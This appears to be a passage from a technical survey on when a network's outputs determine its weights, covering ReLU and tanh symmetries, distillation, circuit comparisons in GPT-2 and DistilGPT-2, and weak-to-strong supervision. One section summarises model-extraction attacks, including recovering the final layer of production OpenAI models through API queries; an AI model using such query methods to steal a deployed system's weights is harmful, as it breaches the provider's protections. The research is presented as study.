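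The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports a theorem that a two-layer ReLU network has no freedom beyond relabelling and rescaling unless two of its units switch on at the same boundary. The three units in the example have three different boundaries, so the theorem as the survey words it must need a further condition to exclude this kind of cancellation. With random weights, an exact cancellation has probability zero.

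In deeper ReLU networks, the outputs may not even determine the number of layers. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

$$\sigma\big(1-\sigma(1-x)\big)=\sigma(x)-\sigma(x-1).$$

The left side has two hidden layers and the right side has one, but both rise from 0 to 1 as $x$ does and are flat elsewhere. Zhang and Bölcskei also translate each network into a formula of a logic whose truth values run from 0 to 1. They show that, apart from degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of that logic can turn one formula into the other in a finite number of steps.

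Many ReLU networks are still identifiable, because their boundaries reveal their structure. A first-layer unit has a flat boundary, whose position fixes the unit's weights up to a scale factor and a sign. A later unit's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier unit's boundary, and the size of the bend depends on the weight between the two units. Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that the boundaries determine all the hidden layers' weights, up to relabelling and rescaling, for almost every network in which the slope of the output changes at each boundary and the boundaries of connected units cross.

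The second condition often matters. Suppose that a second-layer unit is off whenever a particular first-layer unit is on. Small changes to the weight between them then never affect the output, so no set of examples could determine that weight. This is not a rare coincidence, because it can persist when the other weights change slightly.

Phuong and Lampert (2020) showed in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* that, for some ReLU networks, almost no other network of the same architecture computes the same function, except those obtained by relabelling and rescaling the hidden units. They constructed such a network for architectures with at least two units in every hidden layer and layers that never widen from input to output. Because the theorem only establishes that such networks exist, it does not show that a typical trained network is identifiable.

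Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended the result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide. In each one, a whole region of weight settings is identifiable, so Gaussian random weights have a nonzero chance of being identifiable. But they also found regions where the weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though the network has no surplus units. Removing surplus units is therefore not enough to make a ReLU teacher identifiable.

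Experiments in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) indicate that the probability of random weights being identifiable falls toward 0 as the network gets deeper and rises toward 1 as its layers and input get wider.

### Outputs that are close but not equal

All these theorems assume that two networks agree exactly, but a trained student almost never matches its teacher exactly. A small remaining error can be compatible with very different internals. In the two-unit example with S-curves, the averaged student had an error of 0.0116. Saad and Solla's formula gives an error of 0.0111 for a student whose two vectors are the teacher's, both turned by 10 degrees in the plane they span. These errors differ by less than 5 per cent, even though the rotated student has nearly recovered the teacher's units and the averaged student has not separated them at all.

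If the student's weights stay within fixed bounds, a low enough error guarantees a close match to an identifiable teacher. The error varies continuously with the weights and reaches zero only at the teacher's weights and their equivalents, so within the bounds it can come arbitrarily close to zero only near those points. This argument does not show how low the error has to be, and the required level can be extremely low when a teacher unit has little effect on the output.

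Without bounds on the weights, even this guarantee fails. Consider the network

$$f(x)=100\,\sigma(x+0.0001)-100\,\sigma(x).$$

Suppose a network's output is 0 for inputs below $-0.0001$, rises to 0.01 at zero and stays there. The output is always within 0.01 of that of a network whose weights are all zero, but it rises with a slope of 100, which a network with small weights cannot produce. Replacing 100 with a larger number $n$ and 0.0001 with $1/n^2$ brings the outputs closer together and pushes the weights further apart. This example violates what Phuong and Lampert call inverse stability, the property that networks with nearly the same function have nearly the same weights, after allowing for relabelling and rescaling.

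### Inputs from only part of the space

A student is usually trained on its teacher's outputs for only some kinds of input. Vlačić and Bölcskei note that networks matching on only part of the input space, such as a finite training set, can differ internally at least as much as networks that match everywhere.

For tanh networks, exact agreement on any small region is enough in principle, because their functions are so smooth that the values in one region determine the values everywhere. This helps little in practice, because a student that has only averaged the teacher's units can still match its outputs almost exactly on a small region. For example, suppose the teacher computes $\tanh(x_1)+\tanh(x_2)$ and the student has two units that both compute $\tanh((x_1+x_2)/2)$. If both inputs lie between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, the outputs range up to about 0.2 but never differ by more than about 0.0003,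 because tanh is almost a straight line there. On the input $x_1=3$, $x_2=-1$, the teacher's output is 0.23 and the student's is 1.52.

As in Tian's analysis, even a ReLU network's exact outputs on a region do not reveal where a unit's boundary is if it lies outside that region. Phuong and Lampert allow inputs from any bounded region with some volume, but they construct their network so that enough of its units' boundaries fall inside that region to identify every layer.

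Whether the inputs are random or chosen also makes a large difference. Suppose a ReLU unit has a weight vector of length one and a bias of $-5$. If the inputs are Gaussian with variance one, the unit switches on for about one input in 3.5 million, so a million random examples have a 75 per cent chance of never activating it. Someone who can choose the inputs can activate it by trying larger ones. Rolnick and Körding draw the same contrast with earlier work, in which the inputs came from a fixed distribution. In that setting, recovering a network is hard in general, and the positive results covered only certain distributions and networks with one or two layers.

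### Recovering weights from queries

Research on model extraction studies how much of a hidden network someone can recover by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of ReLU networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors in the weights. Some of these networks had random weights, while others had learned to classify handwritten digits or to memorize 1,000 random points. The number of queries grew in proportion to the number of first-layer units. A small fraction of the second-layer weights sometimes remained unknown, as expected when some boundaries never cross. All the networks were small, and adding noise to the outputs makes the method fail.

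Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov went further in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They recovered a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters from roughly three million queries. On every input, the copy's output was within $2^{-25}$, or about 0.00000003, of the original's. For deeper networks, the running time of part of their method grew exponentially with the number of units. Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this obstacle in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) and applied their techniques to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and more than a million parameters.

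For production language models, the best-known result is much narrower. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. This layer turns a model's final internal representation into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. They also found that the two models' representations consist of 1,024 and 2,048 numbers, respectively. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they determined the size of the representation and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. The attack recovered the last layer only up to a change of coordinates, and it did not recover any earlier layers.

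### Language models

The change of coordinates reflects a general limit on what a language model's outputs can determine. The model turns a text $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, its final representation, and has another vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token $y$. Its probability for that token is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Many image classifiers have the same form, with class labels in place of tokens. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) restate a theorem from earlier work about two such models with representations of the same size. If each token has the same probability under both models after every text, the models' representations are the same up to an invertible linear map.

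The proof takes only a few lines. Choose a reference token $y_0$ and subtract its log-probability from that of every other token. The sum in the denominator cancels, leaving

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big).$$

If a second model with vectors $f'$ and $g'$ has the same probabilities, the right-hand sides must be equal too. Now pick as many tokens as the representation has dimensions and put their difference vectors into the columns of a matrix $L$, or $L'$ for the second model. This gives $L^{\mathsf T}f(x)=L'^{\mathsf T}f'(x)$, and therefore

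$$f(x)=A\,f'(x),\qquad A=(L^{\mathsf T})^{-1}L'^{\mathsf T}.$$

The theorem requires that the representations and the difference vectors each span the whole space. Language models can easily satisfy this for the tokens, since they have many more tokens than representation dimensions (GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens). The two models can differ in architecture and number of layers.

The step from the final representation to the scores is linear, which allows the same freedom as in a linear network. Two models with equal outputs can therefore differ in the individual coordinates of their final representations. But if a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates, can detect a concept in one model, another linear probe can detect it equally well in the other.

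The conclusion can fail when the two models' probabilities differ even slightly. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models in which each $f(x)$ points closest to the vector of one favoured token. In the second model, they shuffle the token vectors and move each $f(x)$ along with its favoured token. They then lengthen all the token vectors in both models without changing the representations. Both models put increasing probability on the same favoured token, so their output distributions converge. But tokens have different neighbours in the two models, and no linear map turns one set of representations into the other.

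The table shows some of their measurements. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are equal. The similarity score is 1 when two sets of representations are linearly equivalent.

| Length of the token vectors | KL divergence between the models | Similarity of their representations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
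| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The guarantee fails because some weights can grow without limit, as in the ReLU example with a slope of 100. The KL divergence depends little on tokens that are very unlikely under both models, although their relative scores carry much of the information about the representation.

Trained networks can differ in a similar way. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The two classifiers had almost the same test loss, but the similarity of their representations was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the constructed pairs, because the classifiers' outputs were not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. In separate experiments on artificial data, wider networks tended to learn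 more similar representations.

A different measure of closeness restores the guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' scores before the softmax step turns them into probabilities, after shifting each set of scores to have mean zero. They proved that a small mean squared difference between these scores forces the representations to be nearly linearly equivalent, as long as the scores vary enough in every direction of the representation. A small KL divergence also bounds this difference if every probability in both models is at least some $\tau>0$, but the bound is

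$$\text{squared score distance}\;\le\;\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\times\text{KL divergence}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most $1/50{,}000$, which makes the factor at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 would then allow a squared score distance of more than 2,000, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a language model.

These results cover only the last representation before the softmax. Under the theorem's conditions, two language models with identical outputs must have linearly equivalent final representations, but they might compute those representations in different ways. Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate representations as an open problem.

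## Whether distilled students recover their teacher or only its outputs

In distillation, the teacher gives the student a probability for every class, which is far more information per example than the single number a committee-machine student receives. Small networks can recover their teacher's function this way, but large ones usually disagree with the teacher on many inputs. Where researchers have found parts of a teacher's internal structure in a student, the student had often started from the teacher's weights.

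### The distillation loss

The last layer of a classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax step turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i(\tau)=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the softmax temperature, normally 1. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students to match the teacher's probabilities with both networks at the same raised temperature. For one input the loss is

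$$\mathcal L=-\tau^2\sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}}(\tau)\,\log p_i^{\text{student}}(\tau),$$

often with a smaller term for the correct label. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

Suppose a teacher gives a picture of a car the logits 10 for "car", 4 for "truck" and 0 for "carrot". At temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.9975, 0.0025 and 0.00005. "Truck" is 55 times as likely as "carrot", but both probabilities are so small that they barely affect the loss. At temperature 5 the probabilities become 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09, and the student has to match the difference between "truck" and "carrot" to minimize the loss.

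The gradient of the loss with respect to a student logit $z_i$ is $\tau(p_i^{\text{student}}-p_i^{\text{teacher}})$. When the temperature $\tau$ is much larger than the logits, $e^{z/\tau}$ is close to $1+z/\tau$. If both sets of logits have mean zero and there are $c$ classes, the gradient is then approximately $(z_i-v_i)/c$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit. High-temperature distillation is therefore a least-squares fit to the teacher's logits, much like the squared-error training in the statistical physics models. At lower temperatures, very negative logits have little effect on the loss, which can help a student that is too small to fit all the teacher's logits. In Hinton and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, students with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, while students with 300 or more did about equally well at any temperature above 8.

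They also removed every 3 from one student's training images. The student still classified 87 per cent of the 3s in the test set correctly, and 98.6 per cent after they raised a single bias that training had set too low. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits.

Soft labels might also help by discouraging overconfidence, in which case the particular probabilities would hardly matter. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) compared distillation with label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct class to all the others equally. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 images, accuracy was 35.4 per cent with ordinary labels. Smoothing added 0.4 percentage points and distillation added 25.5. With all the images, smoothing added 0.5 points and distillation added 2.1. The teacher had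 trained on the full dataset, so its soft labels could pass on some of what it had learned from images the student never saw.

### Recovering labels the student never saw

Images of the same class resemble one another, so a student can often classify an unseen image without learning anything specific to its teacher. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data*, Behrens and Zdeborová ruled this out by making the labels random. They drew $n$ Gaussian inputs with $d$ components, gave each a random class and trained a teacher until it had memorized every class assignment. They then trained a student on the teacher's soft labels for a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The top classes in those soft labels contain no information about the classes of the test inputs, because each class was drawn independently. A student that beats chance on the test inputs must therefore have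 learned about the teacher's function from the other information in the soft labels.

The simplest such teacher has two classes and no hidden units. It computes a logit $z=w\cdot x$, whose sign gives the class. If the student receives the logits, each seen item provides one linear equation for the $d$ unknown weights. Random inputs are linearly independent, so the equations have a unique solution as soon as $\rho n\ge d$, or

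$$\alpha=\frac nd\ \ge\ \frac1\rho .$$

The student needs as many labels as the input has dimensions. The teacher can memorize at most two random labels per weight, so $\alpha$ cannot exceed 2. The student can therefore recover a memorizing teacher only if it sees more than half of the list.

When the student is trained on 80 per cent of the list, the threshold is 1.25 items per input. Behrens and Zdeborová measured about 1.26 in networks with 1,600 inputs. At the threshold, the teacher has memorized roughly 2,000 items, and a student trained on its logits for 1,600 of them classifies nearly all of the other 400 correctly. Below the threshold, many weight vectors satisfy the equations. Behrens and Zdeborová used the shortest, which is the part of the teacher's vector that lies in the space spanned by the training items. It points partly in the teacher's direction, so the student does somewhat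 better than chance.

With $c$ classes the network has $c$ times as many weights, but each label supplies about $c$ logits, so the student still needs about $d$ labels. Experiments with up to 50 classes matched this scaling.

Networks with a hidden layer of ReLU units behaved differently. The teacher and student each had 1,000 inputs, 500 hidden units and 100 classes. When the teacher had memorized 25,000 items, students classified all their training items correctly, and their accuracy on the remaining items rose smoothly with the fraction they had trained on. When the teacher had memorized 100,000 items, students trained on larger fractions began to misclassify some of their training items. Above a certain fraction, however, accuracy on both training and unseen items jumped to 100 per cent.

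Behrens and Zdeborová conclude that such a student can reach two solutions. It can memorize the soft labels of its training items, which gives it a little information about unseen items, or it can compute the teacher's function. The student can also switch from memorizing to computing the function within a single training run. Its accuracy on seen and unseen items then levels off at different values before both rise to 100 per cent together.

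The number of labels alone does not explain when the jump occurs. The network has about 550,000 weights, and each soft label over 100 classes supplies 99 independent numbers, so about 5,600 labels give as many equations as unknowns. A student that was trained on 60 per cent of the 25,000 items had nearly three times that many labels but still ended in the memorizing solution. This count is a rough guide, since non-linear equations can have several approximate solutions, but the pattern resembles the metastable averaged state of the committee machines.

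The study did not compare hidden units, so it does not show whether the jump is a specialization transition. Perfect accuracy on the unseen items is good evidence that the student is close to functional recovery. For many ReLU networks, exact functional recovery would mean the hidden units also match, but perfect accuracy does not establish exact recovery, because a student can get every top answer right with logits that differ from the teacher's.

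### Temperature and the smallest probabilities

Near temperature zero, a soft label reduces to the top answer and loses its information about the unseen items. At extremely high temperatures, all the labels look almost uniform. In between, raising the temperature moves the student away from the class labels and toward the teacher's function.

Behrens and Zdeborová studied distillation in small transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They stopped training one teacher when it had memorized its 3,830 training sums, out of 12,769 possible, but had not yet found the rule. Students trained at temperature 10 on some of the memorized sums also recovered others they had not seen, and recovered all of them when trained on enough. On sums the teacher had never seen, they did no better than the teacher, even after training five times as long. At temperature 0.1, the choice of teacher made no difference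 and students with enough data learned the rule themselves, so a student can outperform a poor teacher when it does not recover the teacher's function.

Much of the information is in the smallest probabilities. In the ReLU networks with 100 classes, setting just the smallest entry of each soft label to zero prevented a recovery that would otherwise have succeeded. This matters because distillation often uses only the few largest probabilities. The experiment probably overstates the effect of leaving out the rest, since a zero gives the student a wrong value rather than no value.

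### Memorized items in language models

Behrens and Zdeborová repeated the test with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The inputs were 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned one of 1,000 classes at random, and the teacher and students all started from pretrained GPT-2 weights. Students trained on 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the sequences correctly classified 21, 52 and 65 per cent of the unseen ones, respectively, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance. No setting they tried gave full recovery. Even the largest student training set had only 4,800 soft labels, which contain at most 4.8 million numbers, while GPT-2 has 124 million weights, so the labels could not have determined every weight of an arbitrary teacher.

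Students in ordinary language-model distillation inherit much less of what their teachers have memorized. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with 12 billion parameters on a million passages of web text, then used the same passages to distill it into a student with 1.4 billion. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given 50 tokens, continued with exactly the next 50. The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that a model of the student's size, trained without a teacher, had not. The student reproduced 18 of them, or 0.9 per cent.

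In another pair of models, from the OLMo-2 family, the student nearly matched its teacher's average loss on new text (3.44 against 3.41). But it had memorized only 0.09 per cent of the passages verbatim, compared with the teacher's 8.9 per cent.

Here, raising the temperature had the opposite effect and reduced memorization. The two experiments measure different things. Random labels follow no rule, so a student can answer unseen items only by reproducing the teacher's function. Web text is full of general patterns, and a higher temperature flattens the teacher's labels, which puts less probability on the exact continuation that counts as recall. The web-text student was also much smaller than its teacher, whereas the random-label students mostly matched theirs in size.

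### Agreement with the teacher

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, measured how often a student's top answer agrees with its teacher's, separately from how often the student is right. A small digit classifier distilled into an identical network reached over 99 per cent agreement on test images, given enough training images. With ResNet-56, a much deeper image classifier, agreement on CIFAR-100 stayed below 80 per cent, although the student had the same architecture as the teacher and so could have matched it exactly. Students distilled from a different teacher often agreed with the first one nearly as well, since good classifiers give many of the same correct answers, so not all of the agreement was due to distillation.

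Too little data was not the main cause of the mismatch. Extra images and heavier augmentation only slightly raised agreement between student and teacher on test images, and many students failed to match the teacher even on their own training images. A smaller network, ResNet-20, agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on 79 per cent of its training images after 300 passes through the data and 83 per cent after 5,000.

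Stanton and colleagues then started the student partway between random weights $\theta_r$ and the trained teacher's weights $\theta_t$:

$$\theta_s=\lambda\theta_t+(1-\lambda)\theta_r .$$

For $\lambda$ up to 0.25, training ended in a poor solution far from the teacher. At 0.375, the student's agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The teacher's solution is therefore stable, but gradient descent doesn't reach it from a random start, much as in the hard phase of the simple models. Starting from the teacher's own initial weights did not help. Agreement on test images was 77.1 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent from an unrelated start.

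They also compared internal representations with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is 1 when two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. The students trained from random starts scored between 0.89 and 0.94 at different depths but disagreed with the teacher on 23 per cent of test images. Rotating a layer's representation leaves CKA unchanged, so even a perfect score would not show that units match one for one. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distilling on a small share of the data gives a student much higher CKA with its teacher than training on ordinary labels does. Soft labels therefore seem to make a student's representations more like its teacher's, at least up to rotation.

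### What became of GPT-2's circuits

Researchers comparing language models usually look at parts larger than single hidden units. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP layer then processes each token's representation separately. A circuit is a set of such parts that together perform a task.

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the 12-layer GPT-2 with its six-layer distilled student, DistilGPT-2. One task was to continue a series of numbers scattered through a text. To test whether a part of a model mattered, they replaced its activity with its average activity on scrambled prompts and measured how far the model's preference for the correct number fell.

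| Role of the attention head | In GPT-2 | In DistilGPT-2 | Fall in GPT-2's score without it | Fall in DistilGPT-2's score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | layer 4, head 4 | layer 2, head 4 | 33% | 88% |
| Moves them to the last position | layer 7, head 11 | layer 3, head 11 | 42% | 73% |
| Helps produce the next number | layer 9, head 1 | layer 4, head 1 | 35% | 78% |
| Detects repeated items | layer 1, head 5 | none found | 28% | – |

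The student depended more on each head it kept than the teacher did, presumably because it had fewer backups. One of the student's MLP layers appeared to combine the functions of two teacher layers. The student had no counterpart to a teacher MLP layer that pushed the answer toward the number just given, which was wrong for this task.

Haskins and Adams also ran the test in reverse. They fed the model scrambled numbers, restored one part's activity from a clean run, and checked how much of the correct answer returned. The results of this method, called activation patching, supported the roles in the table. Removing a part can worsen a model's performance for many reasons, so restoring its activity gives stronger evidence about what it contributes.

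But these matches are weak evidence that the student learned the circuit from GPT-2's outputs. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reports that DistilGPT-2 began training with copies of every other GPT-2 layer. In the table, each surviving head keeps its number within its layer. Swapping heads within a layer doesn't change the model's function, so training on outputs does not favor the original numbering. The probability that all three numbers would match by chance is 1 in 1,728. The simplest explanation is that the student started with copies of these heads and training preserved them.

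Faumi and Sumanathilaka found the same pair of heads, GPT-2's layer 9, head 1 and DistilGPT-2's layer 4, head 1, in a different task. The model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should choose a later year. GPT-2 was right 94.0 per cent of the time and DistilGPT-2 87.3 per cent, and the two heads' attention patterns correlated at 0.945. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe this as distillation moving the mechanism to an earlier layer, but copying the teacher's weights would put it there too. By patching, they confirmed that two early heads, which encode the starting year, contribute to the answer in both models, but they did not trace the full causal chain from those heads through the comparison to the output.

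DistilGPT-2 did not recover another GPT-2 circuit, which completes prompts such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" with "Anna". GPT-2 succeeded on 94.8 per cent of such prompts and DistilGPT-2 on 35.2 per cent, which is worse than guessing between the two names. In GPT-2, attention heads in layers 9 to 11 copy the correct name to the end of the prompt. Some student heads had similar attention patterns, with correlations of up to 0.78, but none attended selectively to the correct name. Haskins and Adams found a loose counterpart to the GPT-2 heads, but it attended much more weakly to the correct name, and their student also failed the task. Similar attention patterns are therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

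Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score for comparing models without tracing each circuit by hand. It combines the similarity of matched parts with the similarity of their effects on the task. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.77 on the number task with digits. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 scored 0.94 on a version written in words, which GPT-2 could do and DistilGPT-2 could not, so a student can score high even when it has lost the ability altogether.

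They also found the student more fragile than its teacher in a larger pair, Llama-3.1-8B and a student about half its size. This student also started from its teacher's weights, since they made it by removing half of the teacher's layers and then continuing with distillation. Removing a single part lowered the score on the number task by an average of 0.84 per cent in the teacher and 2.20 per cent in the student.

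### Training on the teacher's internals

If outputs leave a student's internals largely undetermined, one remedy is to train on the internals directly. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025), in *Circuit Distillation*, did this with Llama 3 models, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher and students with 1 and 3 billion. They took attention heads that matter for a task and paired each student head with the teacher head whose removal had the most similar effect on performance. They then minimized

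$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{pairs}}(1-\mathrm{CKA}),$$

where the first term measures how far the student's answers are from the teacher's and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the internal term.

In one task, the models read a text and had to identify which object was in a given box. The larger student started at 72 per cent accuracy, and its teacher scored 85. Ordinary distillation on outputs, which adjusted all of the student's weights, raised its accuracy to 78 per cent. Circuit distillation raised it to 82 while adjusting only about a ninth of the attention heads. Aligning whole layers gave 79 per cent, and aligning randomly paired heads cut accuracy to 63. On questions about what a character in a story believes, circuit distillation had a smaller advantage, scoring 65 per cent against 63 for ordinary distillation.

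Higher accuracy could have other causes, so Wadhwa and colleagues examined the smaller student's internals on new box prompts.

| Student's training | CKA with the paired teacher heads | Attention on the correct object | Correlation of heads' causal importance with the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Teacher's answers only | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Answers and matched heads | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

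The rise in CKA is unsurprising because the training directly rewarded it. The last column is better evidence, since it comes from patching individual heads and was not part of the loss. In the middle row, training on the teacher's answers improved the student but left its heads almost as unlike the teacher's as before. That training used only the teacher's top answers, so soft labels might have changed the heads more.

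The method requires a teacher whose relevant circuit has already been identified, access to that teacher's activations, and a student that can already do the task to some extent. A correlation of 0.55 also falls well short of structural recovery. Still, the experiment shows that a student of this size can come closer to the teacher's mechanism than it does when trained on the teacher's answers alone.

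### How far real distillation meets the theory's conditions

The exact results on recovery assume a realizable task, meaning that the student can represent its teacher exactly. In distillation it usually can't, because most students are smaller than their teachers. DistilGPT-2 kept some of its teacher's parts and approximated or lost others, as a committee machine with too few units does. But a large enough student may still not recover its teacher, as the identical ResNets showed.

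The number of labels is less clearly an obstacle. Borkar and colleagues' million passages contained about 256 million tokens. If each token's soft label supplied 47 independent numbers, the total would equal the teacher's 12 billion weights, and a label over a whole vocabulary can supply far more. Students that learn from generated text get much less information, because one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys at most 16 bits. Even when full soft labels supply more numbers than the teacher has weights, gradient descent may not find the teacher.

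Real inputs also differ from the Gaussian inputs the theory assumes. Text and photographs occupy a small part of the input space and may never reveal what some of the teacher's units do. More varied inputs should help, and Martinelli and colleagues did reconstruct a digit classifier from its outputs on pictures of clothing. But when Stanton and colleagues added noise or unrelated images to a large student's training data, the student agreed less with its teacher. A large student, unlike Martinelli and colleagues' small networks, often cannot fit even the labels it already has, so adding harder ones helps little.

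The largest difference is the starting point. The theory's students start from random weights. DistilGPT-2 and the pruned Llama student started with whole layers of the teacher, so their matching parts are not evidence of what training on outputs alone would have produced. The student models in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments were already pretrained and could do the task partly in their own way. Such a student can improve its answers by adjusting the mechanisms it has, whereas a randomly initialized student on the symmetric plateau can improve only by specializing. The thresholds for specialization therefore do not predict when a pretrained student will adopt its teacher's structure.

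## When a student should not recover its supervisor

Weak-to-strong training reverses the aim of distillation. The supervisor makes mistakes that the student can avoid, so a student that reaches functional recovery has failed, because it reproduces those mistakes.

A student can approach the truth, the supervisor's function or the supervisor's internals. A student that matched the internals would also repeat all of the supervisor's mistakes. Accuracy alone doesn't show which of the three a student is approaching. Suppose a supervisor answers 70 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. A student with the same accuracy might agree with it on every question, or on as few as 40 per cent if the two never make the same mistake.

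### The first experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this kind of training as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on correct labels to make the supervisor, which then labelled new examples. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on those labels, and another copy of the larger model on the correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered,

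$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}},$$

where each word stands for a model's accuracy and the ceiling is the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 75 and the ceiling 90, the PGR is 0.5. An exact copy of the supervisor has a PGR of 0.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination, but the margin varied widely.

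| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language-classification datasets | above 20% even across very large gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | a confidence term in the loss, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 40% across some small gaps | a chain of models of increasing size, each supervising the next |
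| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | about 10%, almost never above 20% | training the student on the text of the replies first, without the preferences, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The confidence term rewards the student for being sure of its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's label. It helped most when the gap between the models was large, and it slightly hurt performance when the gap was small. In follow-up experiments, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several changes to the training and found possible signs of consistent improvement only with a confidence term of this kind.

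### Signs of copied mistakes

Burns and colleagues expected that plain fine-tuning on unlimited data would make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Their students made only a few passes through limited data, but still copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language datasets and 5 on the preference task. These figures measure the harm from training too long, but finding the peak requires the correct labels, so the gain isn't available in practice. With the confidence term, the harm was much smaller on the language datasets.

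They also measured how often the student agreed with its supervisor on test questions. Agreement was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is direct evidence of copying. If a supervisor is right on 70 per cent of the questions and the student agrees with it on 80 per cent, the student must repeat the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 10 per cent of the questions.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes, although they had more capacity to fit them. Similarly, Stanton and colleagues could not get ResNets to match a teacher of the same architecture. Failing to match the teacher is a defect in distillation, but it can help when the labels contain mistakes.

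Burns and colleagues also trained linear probes on the student's final representation, using the correct labels, and averaged the probes' accuracy over some of the language datasets. Accuracy was 72 per cent for the original pretrained model, 78 per cent after fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels, and 82 per cent after fine-tuning on the correct labels instead. The probes were also clearly more accurate than the student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the student's representation, even though its outputs repeated some of the errors. This result concerns representations of the task and does not compare the student's units with the supervisor's.

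The experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be. A model pretrained on human writing is good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas these students had no special practice at predicting what small language models would say. The pretraining text probably also contained material close to the test tasks. As a partial check on this overlap, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise image models pretrained without class labels. The students still did much better than AlexNet.

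### A linear student with too few labels to copy

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), Lang and colleagues describe two ways a student trained only on a supervisor's answers can do better than the supervisor. The student can correct the supervisor's labels, and it can extend what it learns to examples on which the supervisor is unsure. Both require something that makes the supervisor's mistakes harder to fit than its correct labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that a limited number of labels can be enough to do this, even if the student is no more capable than its supervisor.

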